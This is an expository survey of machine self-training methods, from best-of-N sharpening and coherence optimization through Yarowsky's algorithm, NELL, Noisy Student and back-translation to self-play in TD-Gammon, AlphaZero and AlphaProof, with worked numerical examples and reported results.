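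To sharpen the model on all but a fraction ε of prompts, the best-of-N method needs about C/ε samples per prompt and a total number of samples that grows as C/ε². The total also grows with the size of the class of models that the training algorithm can choose from. Huang and colleagues prove that, for some classes of models, no algorithm can do much better if it only draws a fixed number of responses per prompt and looks up their probabilities. Adapting the number of samples to each prompt can reduce the total's dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

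Reinforcement learning can avoid the dependence on coverage if it explores deliberately and the responses have enough structure. Suppose a response consists of 30 independent yes-or-no choices, and the model picks the more probable option 60 percent of the time for each. The most probable response then appears only about once in 4.5 million samples, but a few hundred samples are enough to see which option is more common for each choice. An algorithm can combine those options into the most probable response without having sampled it.

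Huang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for models whose probabilities depend on d known features of each response. An algorithm with an exploration bonus needs a number of samples polynomial in d, while best-of-N sampling can need exponentially many. The proof also requires the most probable response to be clearly more probable than every other one. No such short list of features is known for real language models, and Huang and colleagues describe the example as stylised. The result still shows that self-training can sometimes work despite poor coverage.

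### Whole responses and final answers

The theorems concern whole sequences, including any reasoning, rather than final answers. This can reverse the outcome of the 40 percent example. Suppose the right answer's 40 percent is spread over 400 derivations with 0.1 percent each, while one short derivation of a wrong answer has 2 percent. Sharpening picks the wrong derivation. A majority vote over final answers would pick the right answer, because it adds the probabilities of all derivations that reach the same answer. The vote is also a kind of self-reward, but the theorems for log π(y | x) don't directly cover it.

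Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six sets of questions, sampling 50 responses to each question and choosing the most probable. This beat a single random sample for every model on every set, but it beat greedy decoding only for some combinations of model and question set. Majority voting generally gave larger gains. Choosing the most probable response made results worse when the model was weak at the task or gave higher probability to short responses that skipped the reasoning, as GPT-3.5 did on school-level word problems.

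They then fine-tuned two models on the chosen responses, using four combinations of model and dataset that had looked promising. Accuracy rose by 2 to 19 percent relative to greedy decoding with the original model. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run, which a developer without ground-truth labels might not be able to identify.

### Self-distillation as growing regularization

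Self-distillation means training a model, using its predictions as the labels for a new model of the same kind, and possibly repeating the process. Researchers have often found that the second model is more accurate on new data, although it received no new information about the task. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) explains this for regression, where the labels are numbers, when the training algorithm picks the simplest function that fits the labels to within a set tolerance.

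In their analysis, the labels are a sum of patterns, and each fit keeps a fraction d/(c + d) of each pattern. The number d is large for patterns the algorithm treats as simple, and c measures the strength of the regularization, which pushes the fit towards simple functions. Each round of self-distillation multiplies what is left by a similar fraction, so complex patterns fade much faster than simple ones.

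Suppose c = 1, with d = 9 for a simple pattern and d = 1 for a complex one. Each fit then keeps 90 percent of the simple pattern and 50 percent of the complex one. The truth is 10 units of the simple pattern alone, but label noise has added 6 units of the complex one.

| | Simple pattern (truth: 10) | Complex pattern (truth: 0) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 9.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| After one round of self-distillation | 8.1 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
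| After two rounds | 7.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 |
| After three rounds | 6.6 | 0.4 | 12.0 |

The first round removes more noise than signal. Later rounds have little noise left to remove and mostly shrink the signal. The example keeps c fixed, but in the theorem c tends to grow from round to round as the labels shrink. Eventually a function that predicts zero everywhere fits the labels to within the tolerance, and the solution collapses to zero.

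The improvement comes from a preference for simple functions that was present from the start, so it doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality. It also depends on the true pattern being simpler than the noise. If the true pattern had been the complex one, even the first round would have done harm.

Wang and colleagues connect this result to language models. They ran 15 rounds of R-Zero, a system in which one model writes questions and another trains on its own most common answers. Accuracy peaked in the fourth round and later declined. They argue that once a new round's data adds little to the previous round's, further training resembles self-distillation on the model's most confident outputs. The parallel is suggestive, but Mobahi and colleagues' theorem covers regression with an explicit penalty, not reinforcement learning on a large network.

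### Choosing answers that predict one another

Sharpening treats each question separately. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, study methods that choose the answers to many questions together. For a set of answers a₁ to aₙ, one for each question, they define

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

P is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to an answer when its prompt contains the earlier questions and answers. If the order of the questions makes no difference, coherence is the logarithm of the joint probability of the whole set of answers. Order does make some difference for language models, so this is an approximation. The negative of coherence is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's predictions, so the model can compress a coherent set well.

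Choosing the most coherent set of answers, meaning the set with the highest joint probability, can correct an answer that sharpening gets wrong. For example, ten questions might all depend on one rule, and a model might have learned from two kinds of writers. Forty percent know the rule and answer everything correctly. The other 60 percent guess, and each question has a popular wrong answer that they choose with probability 5/6, independently of their other answers. On any single question, the right answer has probability 40 percent and the popular wrong one has 50 percent, so sharpening takes accuracy to zero. But ten right answers together still have probability 40 percent, while ten popular wrong answers have probability 0.6 × (5/6)¹⁰, or about 10 percent. The most coherent set is therefore entirely correct, and the same would be true with only three questions.

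The most coherent set of answers doesn't always contain the most correct ones, however. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The others almost never use it; half of them choose mustard for burgers and, independently, half choose ketchup for fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent choice because 30 percent of people make it, while only 17.5 percent combine mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. Yet someone guessing a random person's sauces would get more of them right on average by guessing mustard and ketchup, since each has a 35 percent chance of being correct, against about 30 percent for mayonnaise.

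Nobody can compare every possible set of answers when there are many questions, so Qiu and colleagues use a standard method called Gibbs sampling:

1. Start with any answer to each question.
2. Pick a question at random, and put all the other questions in the prompt with their current answers.
3. Draw a new answer to the chosen question, after raising the model's probabilities to a power β and rescaling them.
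4. Return to step 2.

If every set of answers is reachable, the procedure eventually visits each set with a probability proportional to 2^(β × coherence). A large β therefore favours the most coherent sets, but it can make the procedure very slow. In the sauce example, suppose each pair with mayonnaise on only one food has probability 0.1 percent. Starting from mustard and ketchup, a new draw for the fries gives mayonnaise about once in 350 attempts when β is 1, and about once in ten million when β is 3.

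Qiu and colleagues show that debate, in which two copies of a model repeatedly revise opposing arguments in reply to each other, is a version of this procedure with only two prompts. Internal coherence maximization, an experimental method for labelling data without supervision, uses a close variant of the objective, in which the model predicts each answer from all the others.

### What the coherence theorem proves

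The main result, their Theorem 5.5, assumes that N of the questions have ground-truth labels. The algorithm chooses the set of answers that maximises

accuracy on the labelled questions − √((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N))

where L is the description length of the answers in bits and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Any probability distribution over sets of answers can supply the description length. The theorem gives a lower bound on the accuracy of the result, and the bound is highest when that distribution is as close as possible to the one that generated the true answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest available approximation, so coherence under such a model gives the best guarantee of this type.

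They acknowledge that the method with the best lower bound may not be the best in practice. The bound is also weak. It assumes that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length, and its main penalty is √(2 log₂(1/δ)/N), so the penalty exceeds 100 percentage points unless N is far more than twice the description length. If 1,000 answers take two bits each to describe, the bound guarantees nothing without many more than 4,000 labels. It is more informative when the answers are so predictable from one another that a few bits describe them all.

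The account of closed loops depends on a conjecture by Qiu and colleagues that maximising coherence alone under a trained model is equivalent to maximising the objective with labels, because the model already reflects its earlier training examples. The equivalence would hold only for a suitable number of unlabelled questions. Their argument relies on two unproved approximations, one about how training loss relates to accuracy and one about how averages behave as the number of questions grows.

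A small experiment supports the general idea. Qiu and colleagues applied Gibbs sampling to a one-billion-parameter language model, using 100 school-level word problems in each run. In the best of four settings, average accuracy rose from 25 to 36 percent over 40 rounds, and accuracy on separate test questions rose from about 30 to 40 percent. In early trials the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow range, so the researchers drew half of the new answers using the original prompt. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 46 percent, about ten points above the final result, but finding that round requires ground-truth labels.

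### When the errors are coherent

In the ten-question example, the most coherent set of answers was correct because the guessers' mistakes were independent. Suppose instead that 50 percent of writers apply the same mistaken rule to every question. The ten wrong answers then have a joint probability of 50 percent, against 40 percent for the ten right ones, so the most coherent set is entirely wrong. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because the mistaken rule predicts its own answers as well as the correct rule predicts the right ones.

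Qiu and colleagues reply that a pretrained model has learned from so much text that a false theory will usually conflict with some of it. They also expect models with stronger reasoning to find more of these conflicts. The argument is plausible for a mistaken rule about falling objects if the questions also cover measurements that contradict it. It is less convincing for a narrow set of questions, or for a misconception that few texts challenge. Qiu and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether the pretrained model's knowledge is enough to single out the truth. They also warn that accuracy could fall arbitrarily far if the unlabelled questions cover a topic that the labelled training data barely touched.

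Qiu and colleagues' test with deliberate errors has a similar limit. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to mathematics problems and for incorrect but convincing ones, and scored both with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. But honest solutions to related problems made one another more predictable than the deceptive ones did, so they scored higher on coherence. Qiu and colleagues conclude that being plausible across many related contexts amounts to being truthful. The test doesn't establish this, because they asked GPT-5 to make the false solutions convincing, not consistent with one another.

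A little outside information can make a large difference in such cases. In the example with the shared mistaken rule, a correct label for any one of the ten questions eliminates that rule, and the most coherent answers to the other nine are then correct.

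## Experiments that start from a few labelled examples

Long before large language models, researchers built systems that learned a lot from a little human input. They labelled a few examples, or wrote down a few clues, and had a model label the rest. They reserved the ground-truth labels for scoring.

### Two seed words for "plant"

Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, needed as few as two words of seed data. His task was to work out which sense of an ambiguous word a writer intended, for example whether "plant" meant a living thing or a factory. His algorithm exploits two regularities of language. Nearby words usually give the sense away, and a writer who repeats the word in one document nearly always means the same thing each time. For "plant", it works as follows:

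1. Collect every use of "plant" in a large body of text. There were 7,538, all unlabelled.
2. Pick a seed word for each sense, and label the uses that occur with it. "Life" gave 82 living plants and "manufacturing" gave 106 factories, which left 98 percent of the uses unlabelled.
3. Build a decision list, which ranks clues by how strongly they favour one sense in the labelled uses. A clue's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two senses when the clue is present.
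4. Label each use by the highest-ranked clue near it, ignoring all other clues, and keep the labels whose probability is above a threshold.
5. If several uses in a document already have the same label, consider extending it to the others. (This step is optional.)
6. Return to step 3 with the larger labelled set, and stop when the set of unlabelled uses no longer changes.

The phrase "the loss of animal and plant species" contains neither seed word. But "animal" often appeared near "plant life", so it was on the first decision list, with a score of 6.27 for the living sense. The algorithm then used "animal" to label new text, from which it learned further clues. By the end, clues such as "plant growth" and a nearby "car" had replaced the seed words at the top of the list.

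Yarowsky tested the method on twelve words, and compared it with the same kind of decision list trained on hand labels:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common sense | 63.9% |
| Two seed words | 90.6% |
| Seeds from dictionary definitions | 94.8% |
| Seeds from a short list of nearby words, sorted by a person | 95.5% |
| Dictionary seeds, with the document rule in every round | 96.5% |
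| Supervised training on hand labels | 96.1% |

The 96.5 percent is not clear evidence that self-training beat supervised training, because the supervised version did not use the document rule. The fairer comparison is without that rule, where self-training scored 95.5 percent and supervised training scored 96.1 percent. These scores are still very close, considering that a person typically spent under two minutes per ambiguous word sorting the nearby words.

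Poorly chosen seeds could make the algorithm less accurate than always guessing a word's more common sense. For "sake", which can mean a benefit or a drink, two seed words gave 59.6 percent accuracy, compared with 82.8 percent for that guess. Seeds from a dictionary raised accuracy to 95.8 percent. A use loses its label if later evidence pushes the probability below the threshold. Yarowsky reports that this removed most early mistakes, but that some strong clues could become firmly associated with the wrong sense.

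The Association for Computational Linguistics gave Yarowsky's paper a Test-of-Time Award in 2020.

### Two views of a web page

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, offered an explanation of why such loops work. They considered examples that come with two separate descriptions, or views, such as a web page's own words and the words in the links pointing to it. Co-training trains one classifier on each view and lets each supply labels for the other. They described Yarowsky's algorithm as a case of this, where one view is the text around the word and the other is the document it appears in.

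Their theory assumes that each view is enough to classify an example correctly, and that the views are independent of each other once the true label is known. Independence matters because it turns one classifier's systematic mistakes into random noise for the other. Suppose that half of all pages are course pages, that a link classifier is right 70 percent of the time on both kinds of page, and that "homework" appears on 60 percent of course pages and 5 percent of others. Among pages that the link classifier labels as course pages, 43.5 percent contain "homework" (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 5), compared with 21.5 percent of the rest. The page classifier can learn from these labels that "homework" indicates a course page, even though 30 percent of them are wrong. But if the pages wrongly labelled as course pages were all timetables, the page classifier would learn to label timetables as course pages.

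Blum and Mitchell prove that, under these assumptions, unlabelled examples can improve a predictor from slightly better than chance to arbitrarily high accuracy, if the task can be learned from randomly mislabelled examples. They also point out that the independence assumption is suspiciously strong. If it held exactly, the unlabelled pages alone would leave only four possible classifiers: the right one, its opposite, and the two that give every page the same label.

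Their experiment used 1,051 pages from four university computer science departments, of which 22 percent were course home pages. They set aside 263 pages for testing and labelled just 12 of the others, three course pages and nine non-course pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier chose the one page it was most confident was a course page and the three it was most confident were not, and added them to the shared training set. The table shows error rates averaged over five random splits of the data:

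| Training | Page words | Link words | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

The link classifier improved little, perhaps because links contain few words, but it was evidently good enough to help halve the page classifier's errors. Blum and Mitchell did not train a classifier on ground-truth labels for the other 776 pages, so the experiment doesn't show how close co-training came to oracle supervision. The method found practical uses, including on a job-search website and in a directory of distance education for the US Department of Labor.

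### Semantic drift

A system that adds its own labels to its training data can also get steadily worse. If it learns a bad clue from one mislabelled example, it uses that clue to mislabel more examples in the same way, and these errors make the clue look more reliable. Researchers who extract facts from text call this semantic drift.

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, tried to keep early mistakes from leading to more mistakes by having one system learn many things at once. The system, NELL, collected facts from the web in 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team. Each started with 10 to 15 examples. The categories and relations constrained one another. NELL would not accept something as a city if it had already put it in a category that excludes cities. It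 would not accept that a person played for a team without evidence that the person was an athlete and the team was a team.

NELL also combined four components with different methods. One learned phrases such as "mayor of X", one mined lists and tables, one looked at the form of a name, and one inferred new facts from old ones. The idea was that components with independent errors would rarely make the same mistake. NELL accepted a candidate fact if one component was more than 90 percent confident in it or if several proposed it with less confidence. People checked only the inference rules, which took a few minutes after every ten rounds.

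In 67 days NELL accepted 242,453 facts. Carlson and colleagues had human judges check a random 100 from each third of the run, and the share that was correct fell from 90 to 71 and then 57 percent. Accuracy fell partly because NELL found the easy facts first, but there was also clear drift. For example, NELL had correctly classified cookies as baked goods. From web pages about browser settings it then learned "X are enabled in" as a phrase that identifies baked goods, and so it proposed "persistent cookies". The component that looks at the form of a name also classified these as baked goods, because the phrase ends in "cookies". The two components used different methods but made the same mistake because both had learned from the same entry.

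The confidence formula had the same weakness. If a candidate was found with c learned phrases, the phrase component assigned it a probability of 1 − 0.5^c. Four phrases gave 94 percent, enough for NELL to accept the fact on that component's evidence alone. This is reasonable if each phrase is wrong half the time, independently of the others, but four phrases learned from the same group of spam-filled websites provide little more evidence than one. Unlike Yarowsky's algorithm, NELL never withdrew a fact it had accepted.

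The drift varied widely across categories. In samples of 25, the facts about scientists were at least 96 percent correct throughout, and those about which company a chief executive ran were all correct. Card games fell from 40 percent correct to 20 percent to none as spam from casino websites took over the category, while the number of new entries per period rose from 584 to 2,472. The run had no uncoupled version for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much worse the drift would have been without the constraints. NELL kept running for years and eventually held more than 80 million beliefs, each with a confidence weight.

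### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

Image researchers found the same problem in a single neural network. In the pseudo-labelling method that Dong-Hyun Lee proposed in 2013, a network learns from a few labelled images, predicts a class for each unlabelled one, and then trains on its predictions as if they were true labels. If it classifies a blurred cat as a dog with 55 percent confidence, the next update pushes that confidence towards 100 percent. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) describe this as confirmation bias, in which the network fits its own mistakes, becomes more confident in them, and then becomes harder to correct.

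One experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with 4,000 labelled images and the rest of the training set treated as unlabelled. Plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.4 percent. Adding mixup, a method that trains the network on blends of two images, cut this to 7.2 percent. A blend might be 70 percent cat and 30 percent lorry, with a label in the same proportions, which discourages the network from making overconfident predictions.

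Mixup was not enough with only 500 labels, and the error rate was 32.1 percent. The network trains on batches of 100 images, and on average only one image in each batch had a human label. Arazo and colleagues therefore required a minimum number of human-labelled images in each batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias gets worse as labels become scarcer, and that extra pseudo-labels help more when they are added early in training. We would expect this if most of the harm comes from early mistakes that the network never unlearns.

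Arazo and colleagues also had to stop the network from giving every image the same class, which is an easy way to match poor early predictions. They added a penalty that pushes the average prediction towards an equal share for each class. This works on CIFAR-10 because its classes are equally common, but someone had to supply that information.

### Noisy Student

Pseudo-labels can help even when human labels are plentiful. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) trained a teacher on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and used it to label images from a separate collection of about 300 million. They then trained a student on both sets, made the student the new teacher, and repeated the process.

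Many of the unlabelled images belonged to no ImageNet class, so Xie and colleagues used a small ImageNet classifier to discard any image whose predicted class had a confidence of 0.3 or less. For each class, they kept up to 130,000 of the images with the highest confidence, and they duplicated some images in classes that had fewer. This left 81 million different images.

The teacher labels clean images, but the student has to reproduce those labels under noise. Training distorts the student's images, for instance by shifting them, and randomly switches off parts of its network. Without noise, a student with the same architecture could fit the labels best by copying the teacher exactly, mistakes included. With distorted images, the student has to give the same answer for many versions of a photo, which is the agreement between neighbours that the expansion theorems rely on. The teacher labels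 images with its whole network, which behaves roughly like an average of many smaller ones. With parts of its own network switched off, the student has to match that average using only the rest.

After three rounds, accuracy on ImageNet reached 88.4 percent, a record at the time and 3.4 points above the best earlier result for the same family of networks. Using a larger network accounted for 0.5 points, and Xie and colleagues attribute the other 2.9 to their method. When they used the same network as teacher and student and did only one round, the gain was about 0.8 points, which suggests that much of the full gain depended on the larger student, the repetition or the heavier use of unlabelled images.

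The improvement was much larger on ImageNet-A, a set of photos that earlier classifiers often misclassified. The large network scored 49.6 percent after ordinary training and 83.7 percent after Noisy Student training. ImageNet accuracy alone understates how much the student improved by training on many more kinds of image.

Xie and colleagues found in preliminary tests that methods in which a network labels data for itself during training worked less well on ImageNet, because the network's early predictions are poor. In their own method, the teacher finishes training on human labels before it labels anything, so the first pseudo-labels are much better.

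### Translation from unpaired text

Translation systems usually learn from sentences that people have translated, which are scarce for most pairs of languages. Back-translation uses ordinary text in a single language. To improve an English-to-German model, a developer takes a real German sentence, such as "Der Hund schläft", and has a German-to-English model translate it, perhaps badly, as "The dog sleep". The English-to-German model then trains on this pair, with the bad English as the input and the real German as the correct output.

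The pseudo-labelled part of each pair is the input, so the model learns to produce sentences that a person wrote, even when its teacher was poor. In iterative back-translation, the improved English-to-German model translates real English text to make training pairs for the German-to-English model, which then makes better pairs for the English-to-German model. Researchers have started this loop without any translated sentences, for example by using a rough word-for-word dictionary that a program builds by comparing how words are used in the two languages.

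Real text keeps the output fluent but doesn't guarantee that it means the same as the input. Suppose both models swap Monday and Tuesday. One translates "Montag" as "Tuesday" and the other translates "Tuesday" as "Montag", so every invented pair is consistent with the mistake. The two days appear in such similar sentences that text in each language alone provides little evidence of the mistake, but a few translated sentences mentioning Monday would reveal it.

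### Instructions from 175 seed tasks

A base model may respond to "List three uses of vinegar" with more exam questions instead of an answer. Self-Instruct, a method from 2022, was designed to teach a model to follow instructions without paying people to write thousands of examples. It started with a pool of 175 tasks written by people. The program repeatedly prompted the model with a few tasks from the pool to generate new ones, along with inputs and answers for them. It discarded new tasks that were too similar to existing ones and added the rest to the pool. The developers then fine-tuned the same model on the resulting large set of instructions and answers.

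The filter mainly checked whether a task was new, not whether its answer was right. When the researchers reviewed a sample, most instructions made sense but many answers contained errors. The fine-tuned model still followed instructions much better than the base model. The most likely explanation is elicitation, in which fine-tuning draws out what a model has already learned. Even a flawed answer about vinegar shows that an instruction calls for an answer, and the model had already learned about vinegar from its original training text.

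Flawed answers matter more when training a model to do mathematics better, because a wrong solution may teach a wrong method. R-Zero, which also generates its own questions, declined after its first few rounds, a pattern also seen in NELL. Other recent experiments start from only one problem with a known answer, but a program then checks every attempt at it.

### Human labels as the measure of success

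Nearly all these experiments used human judgement as the ground truth. Yarowsky's supervised baseline and test answers both came from hand labelling. People also judged whether NELL's facts were correct, and after debate they accepted "green leafy salad" as a vegetable. Several students clearly beat their seed data or their teachers by this measure.

A student model's test score can't show that it is more accurate than the people who labelled the test. If annotators mislabel 3 percent of the test photos, a student that labels every photo correctly will score 97 percent, while one that matches all the annotators' labels, including the mistakes, will score 100.

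## Self-play in games and formal proof

The rules of a game determine the result of every training game, just as they do in the final match against people, so nobody has to label the results. In mathematics, a proof checker also removes the need for human labels, because it is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

### TD-Gammon

Around 1990, Gerald Tesauro of IBM used two methods to train neural networks to play backgammon. His first program, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games and won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. Its successor, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself (Tesauro, 1995, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*).

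TD-Gammon's network estimates the expected result from any position. On each turn, the program scores every position it could legally move to and picks the best. The training algorithm then moves the network's estimate for the previous position closer to its estimate for the new one. For example, if White's estimated chance of winning rises from 55 to 62 percent after one move, the algorithm raises the earlier estimate. At the end of the game, the algorithm uses the actual result in place of the next estimate.

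The network started with random moves, so early games could last thousands of turns instead of the usual 50 to 60. The best network given only the checkers' positions reached Neurogammon's level after 200,000 games. Tesauro then added the features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon, and the resulting program became much stronger than Neurogammon. The best versions of TD-Gammon therefore relied partly on human expertise.

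TD-Gammon 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Because dice add luck, 40 games are too few to separate players that close, so the result suggests rough equality with the best human players. TD-Gammon also changed how experts played. For 30 years, nearly all of them had made a risky move called slotting with certain opening rolls. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, a few top players tried it and won tournaments, and slotting virtually disappeared. Those wins are better evidence for the new move than the program's own analysis, because they didn't depend on its estimates.

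### Expert iteration

TD-Gammon did little or no searching ahead. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, combined self-play with search in a method called expert iteration. The "expert" in the name is a search program, and the "apprentice" is a neural network that chooses moves without looking ahead. The method works as follows:

1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
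2. In each position, the expert searches ahead, concentrating on moves the apprentice rates highly, and usually finds a better choice than the apprentice's own.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the apprentice to imitate the expert's choices.
4. The expert uses the improved apprentice to guide its next searches, and the process repeats.

In ordinary imitation learning the expert stays the same, so a perfect apprentice would only equal it, but here the expert improves too. The speed of progress depends on how much better the search is than the apprentice's first guess, and how much of that advantage the apprentice keeps after training.

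Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They began with a search that had no network and judged moves by playing out random games. An apprentice network trained to imitate this search won 87 of 162 games against it, roughly matching it without looking ahead. When they used the apprentice to guide the search, the combination won 97 percent of its games against the original. Running the network halved the speed of the search, but what the apprentice had learned from many positions helped far more than extra computation on one. Doubling the number of simulations in the original search gave it only a 56 percent win rate against the unmodified version.

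The final program won 75 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0 when each ran 10,000 simulations per move. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009, but the test used a small 9×9 board, and a stronger version than 1.0 existed but was not available. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the loop works than that it produced the best Hex player.

### A worked Go position

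Silver and colleagues independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero. Its network takes a Go position and produces a probability for each move, called the prior, and a value between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). In each simulation, the search follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position. At every step on the way, the search picks the move a with the highest score:

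score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

P(a) is the prior, N(a) is the number of earlier simulations that chose the move, and Q(a) is the average value of the positions they reached. The constant c controls how much the search explores.

Suppose a position has three possible moves, c is 1 and the program runs 1,600 simulations, as AlphaGo Zero did in training. The search might end with these invented numbers:

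| Move | Prior | Average value | Visits | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.15 | 391 | 24.4% |
| B | 30% | 0.20 | 1,200 | 75.0% |
| C | 10% | −0.19 | 9 | 0.6% |

The prior matters most at the start. If the average values were the same throughout, A would have about ten of the first 16 visits and B six. As a move gets more visits, the second term of its score shrinks and its average value matters more, so most later simulations choose B. After 1,600 simulations, all three scores are about 0.21. C has few visits because its prior is low and the positions after it looked bad.

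The training target is each move's share of the visits. Training moves the network's prior from 60, 30 and 10 percent towards 24, 75 and 1 percent, and in a similar position the next search will start by favouring B. Training also moves the network's value for the position towards +1 if the player to move went on to win the game, and towards −1 otherwise. The full loss function, which training minimises, is

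loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + a penalty on large parameters

where z is the result, v is the network's value, π(a) is the target and p(a) is the prior.

A simpler target would be B alone, since the search visited it most. Anthony and colleagues compared the two targets in Hex. The resulting networks predicted the search's most-visited move about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. On the Elo rating scale, a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75 percent of games. Visit shares penalise the network less for confusing two moves of similar strength, so training concentrates on positions where the choice matters.

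### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it the rules of Go, including scoring, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change the game. The network's only inputs were the stones on the board and their recent history. The designers also chose the network's architecture and tuned the search, but they used no human games.

In the first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and at the end of the run it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. A second run used a larger network and 29 million games over 40 days. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move:

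| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used hand-designed features. Self-play evidently took Master beyond human level despite that start. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, but this doesn't prove that the human games held Master back, since the two programs differed in other ways.

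Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network is rated more than 2,000 points below the full program, so the program's superhuman strength depends on searching during the game as well as on what the network learned.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture to predict expert moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. It predicted 60.4 percent of moves correctly in unseen KGS games, a record at the time. It also predicted professional players' moves and game results better than the self-trained network did. Yet the self-trained player beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. If the researchers had used agreement with experts as the test, they would have picked the weaker player.

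AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and reached superhuman strength in all three. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero still won games against Stockfish, so its network must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine.

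### What the loop needs

The results of AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games contain at most one bit each, or about 0.6 megabytes in total. Most of the training signal came from visit counts that the program computed itself. But the results tie the value estimates to real wins and losses. Without them, a network could rate every position as even, and training would never correct it because its successive estimates would always agree. The search would then have no basis for choosing one move over another.

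A program that searches with the wrong rules will plan for positions that can't occur. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned a model of the game from experience and searched with that. It still needed the real rules to determine legal moves and results in the games it learned from.

A person playing ten games a day would need about 8,000 years to play 29 million games. Computers can play that many because a simulated game needs no physical board and finishes in minutes or less. By contrast, Tesauro points out that someone training a program to trade in financial markets may have only a fixed amount of historical data.

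Search seems the easiest ingredient to omit, at least in backgammon, where TD-Gammon's first version played at an advanced level without searching beyond its own next move. In Hex, however, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm without search improved more slowly than expert iteration and produced weaker networks, though both started from the same network.

Self-play also has to produce a variety of positions. Dice do this in backgammon, but Tesauro warns that in a game without chance, a program might explore only a narrow range of positions and learn a terrible strategy that works when it plays itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. AlphaGo Zero's designers therefore added random noise to the prior move probabilities at the start of each search and had the program choose its first 30 moves in each game partly at random.

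### Beating a superhuman Go program

Even millions of varied games can leave a program with a serious weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The trained programs won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They win by luring KataGo into serious blunders, and don't play Go well in general. The same attack worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts also learned the attack and could use it to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help.

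The rules of Go scored every game correctly, so the external check was sound. The likely problem is that this check covers only the games that are played. A program training against copies of itself rarely meets an opponent that deliberately steers towards strange positions, so it has little chance to learn that it misjudges them. Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the main weakness.

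In *Learning to Play* (2020), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, Aske Plaat considers it certain that programs have surpassed human reasoning in board games. That is true if surpassing means beating the best people in ordinary play, but a program can do that without choosing better moves than a person in every position. Elo ratings obscure this difference because they put all players on one scale, which implies that a program that beats the champions should also beat anyone the champions would beat. A system's worst positions may matter more than its rating when it faces people who want it to fail.

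### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that adapts AlphaZero's method to mathematics. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. Proving a theorem becomes a game for one player. The position is the list of things still to prove, a move is a short command called a tactic, and the player wins when Lean accepts the finished proof. The player loses one point per tactic, which encourages short proofs. If a tactic splits the problem into two parts that need three and seven more tactics, the program counts only the longer part, so the resulting position is worth −7.

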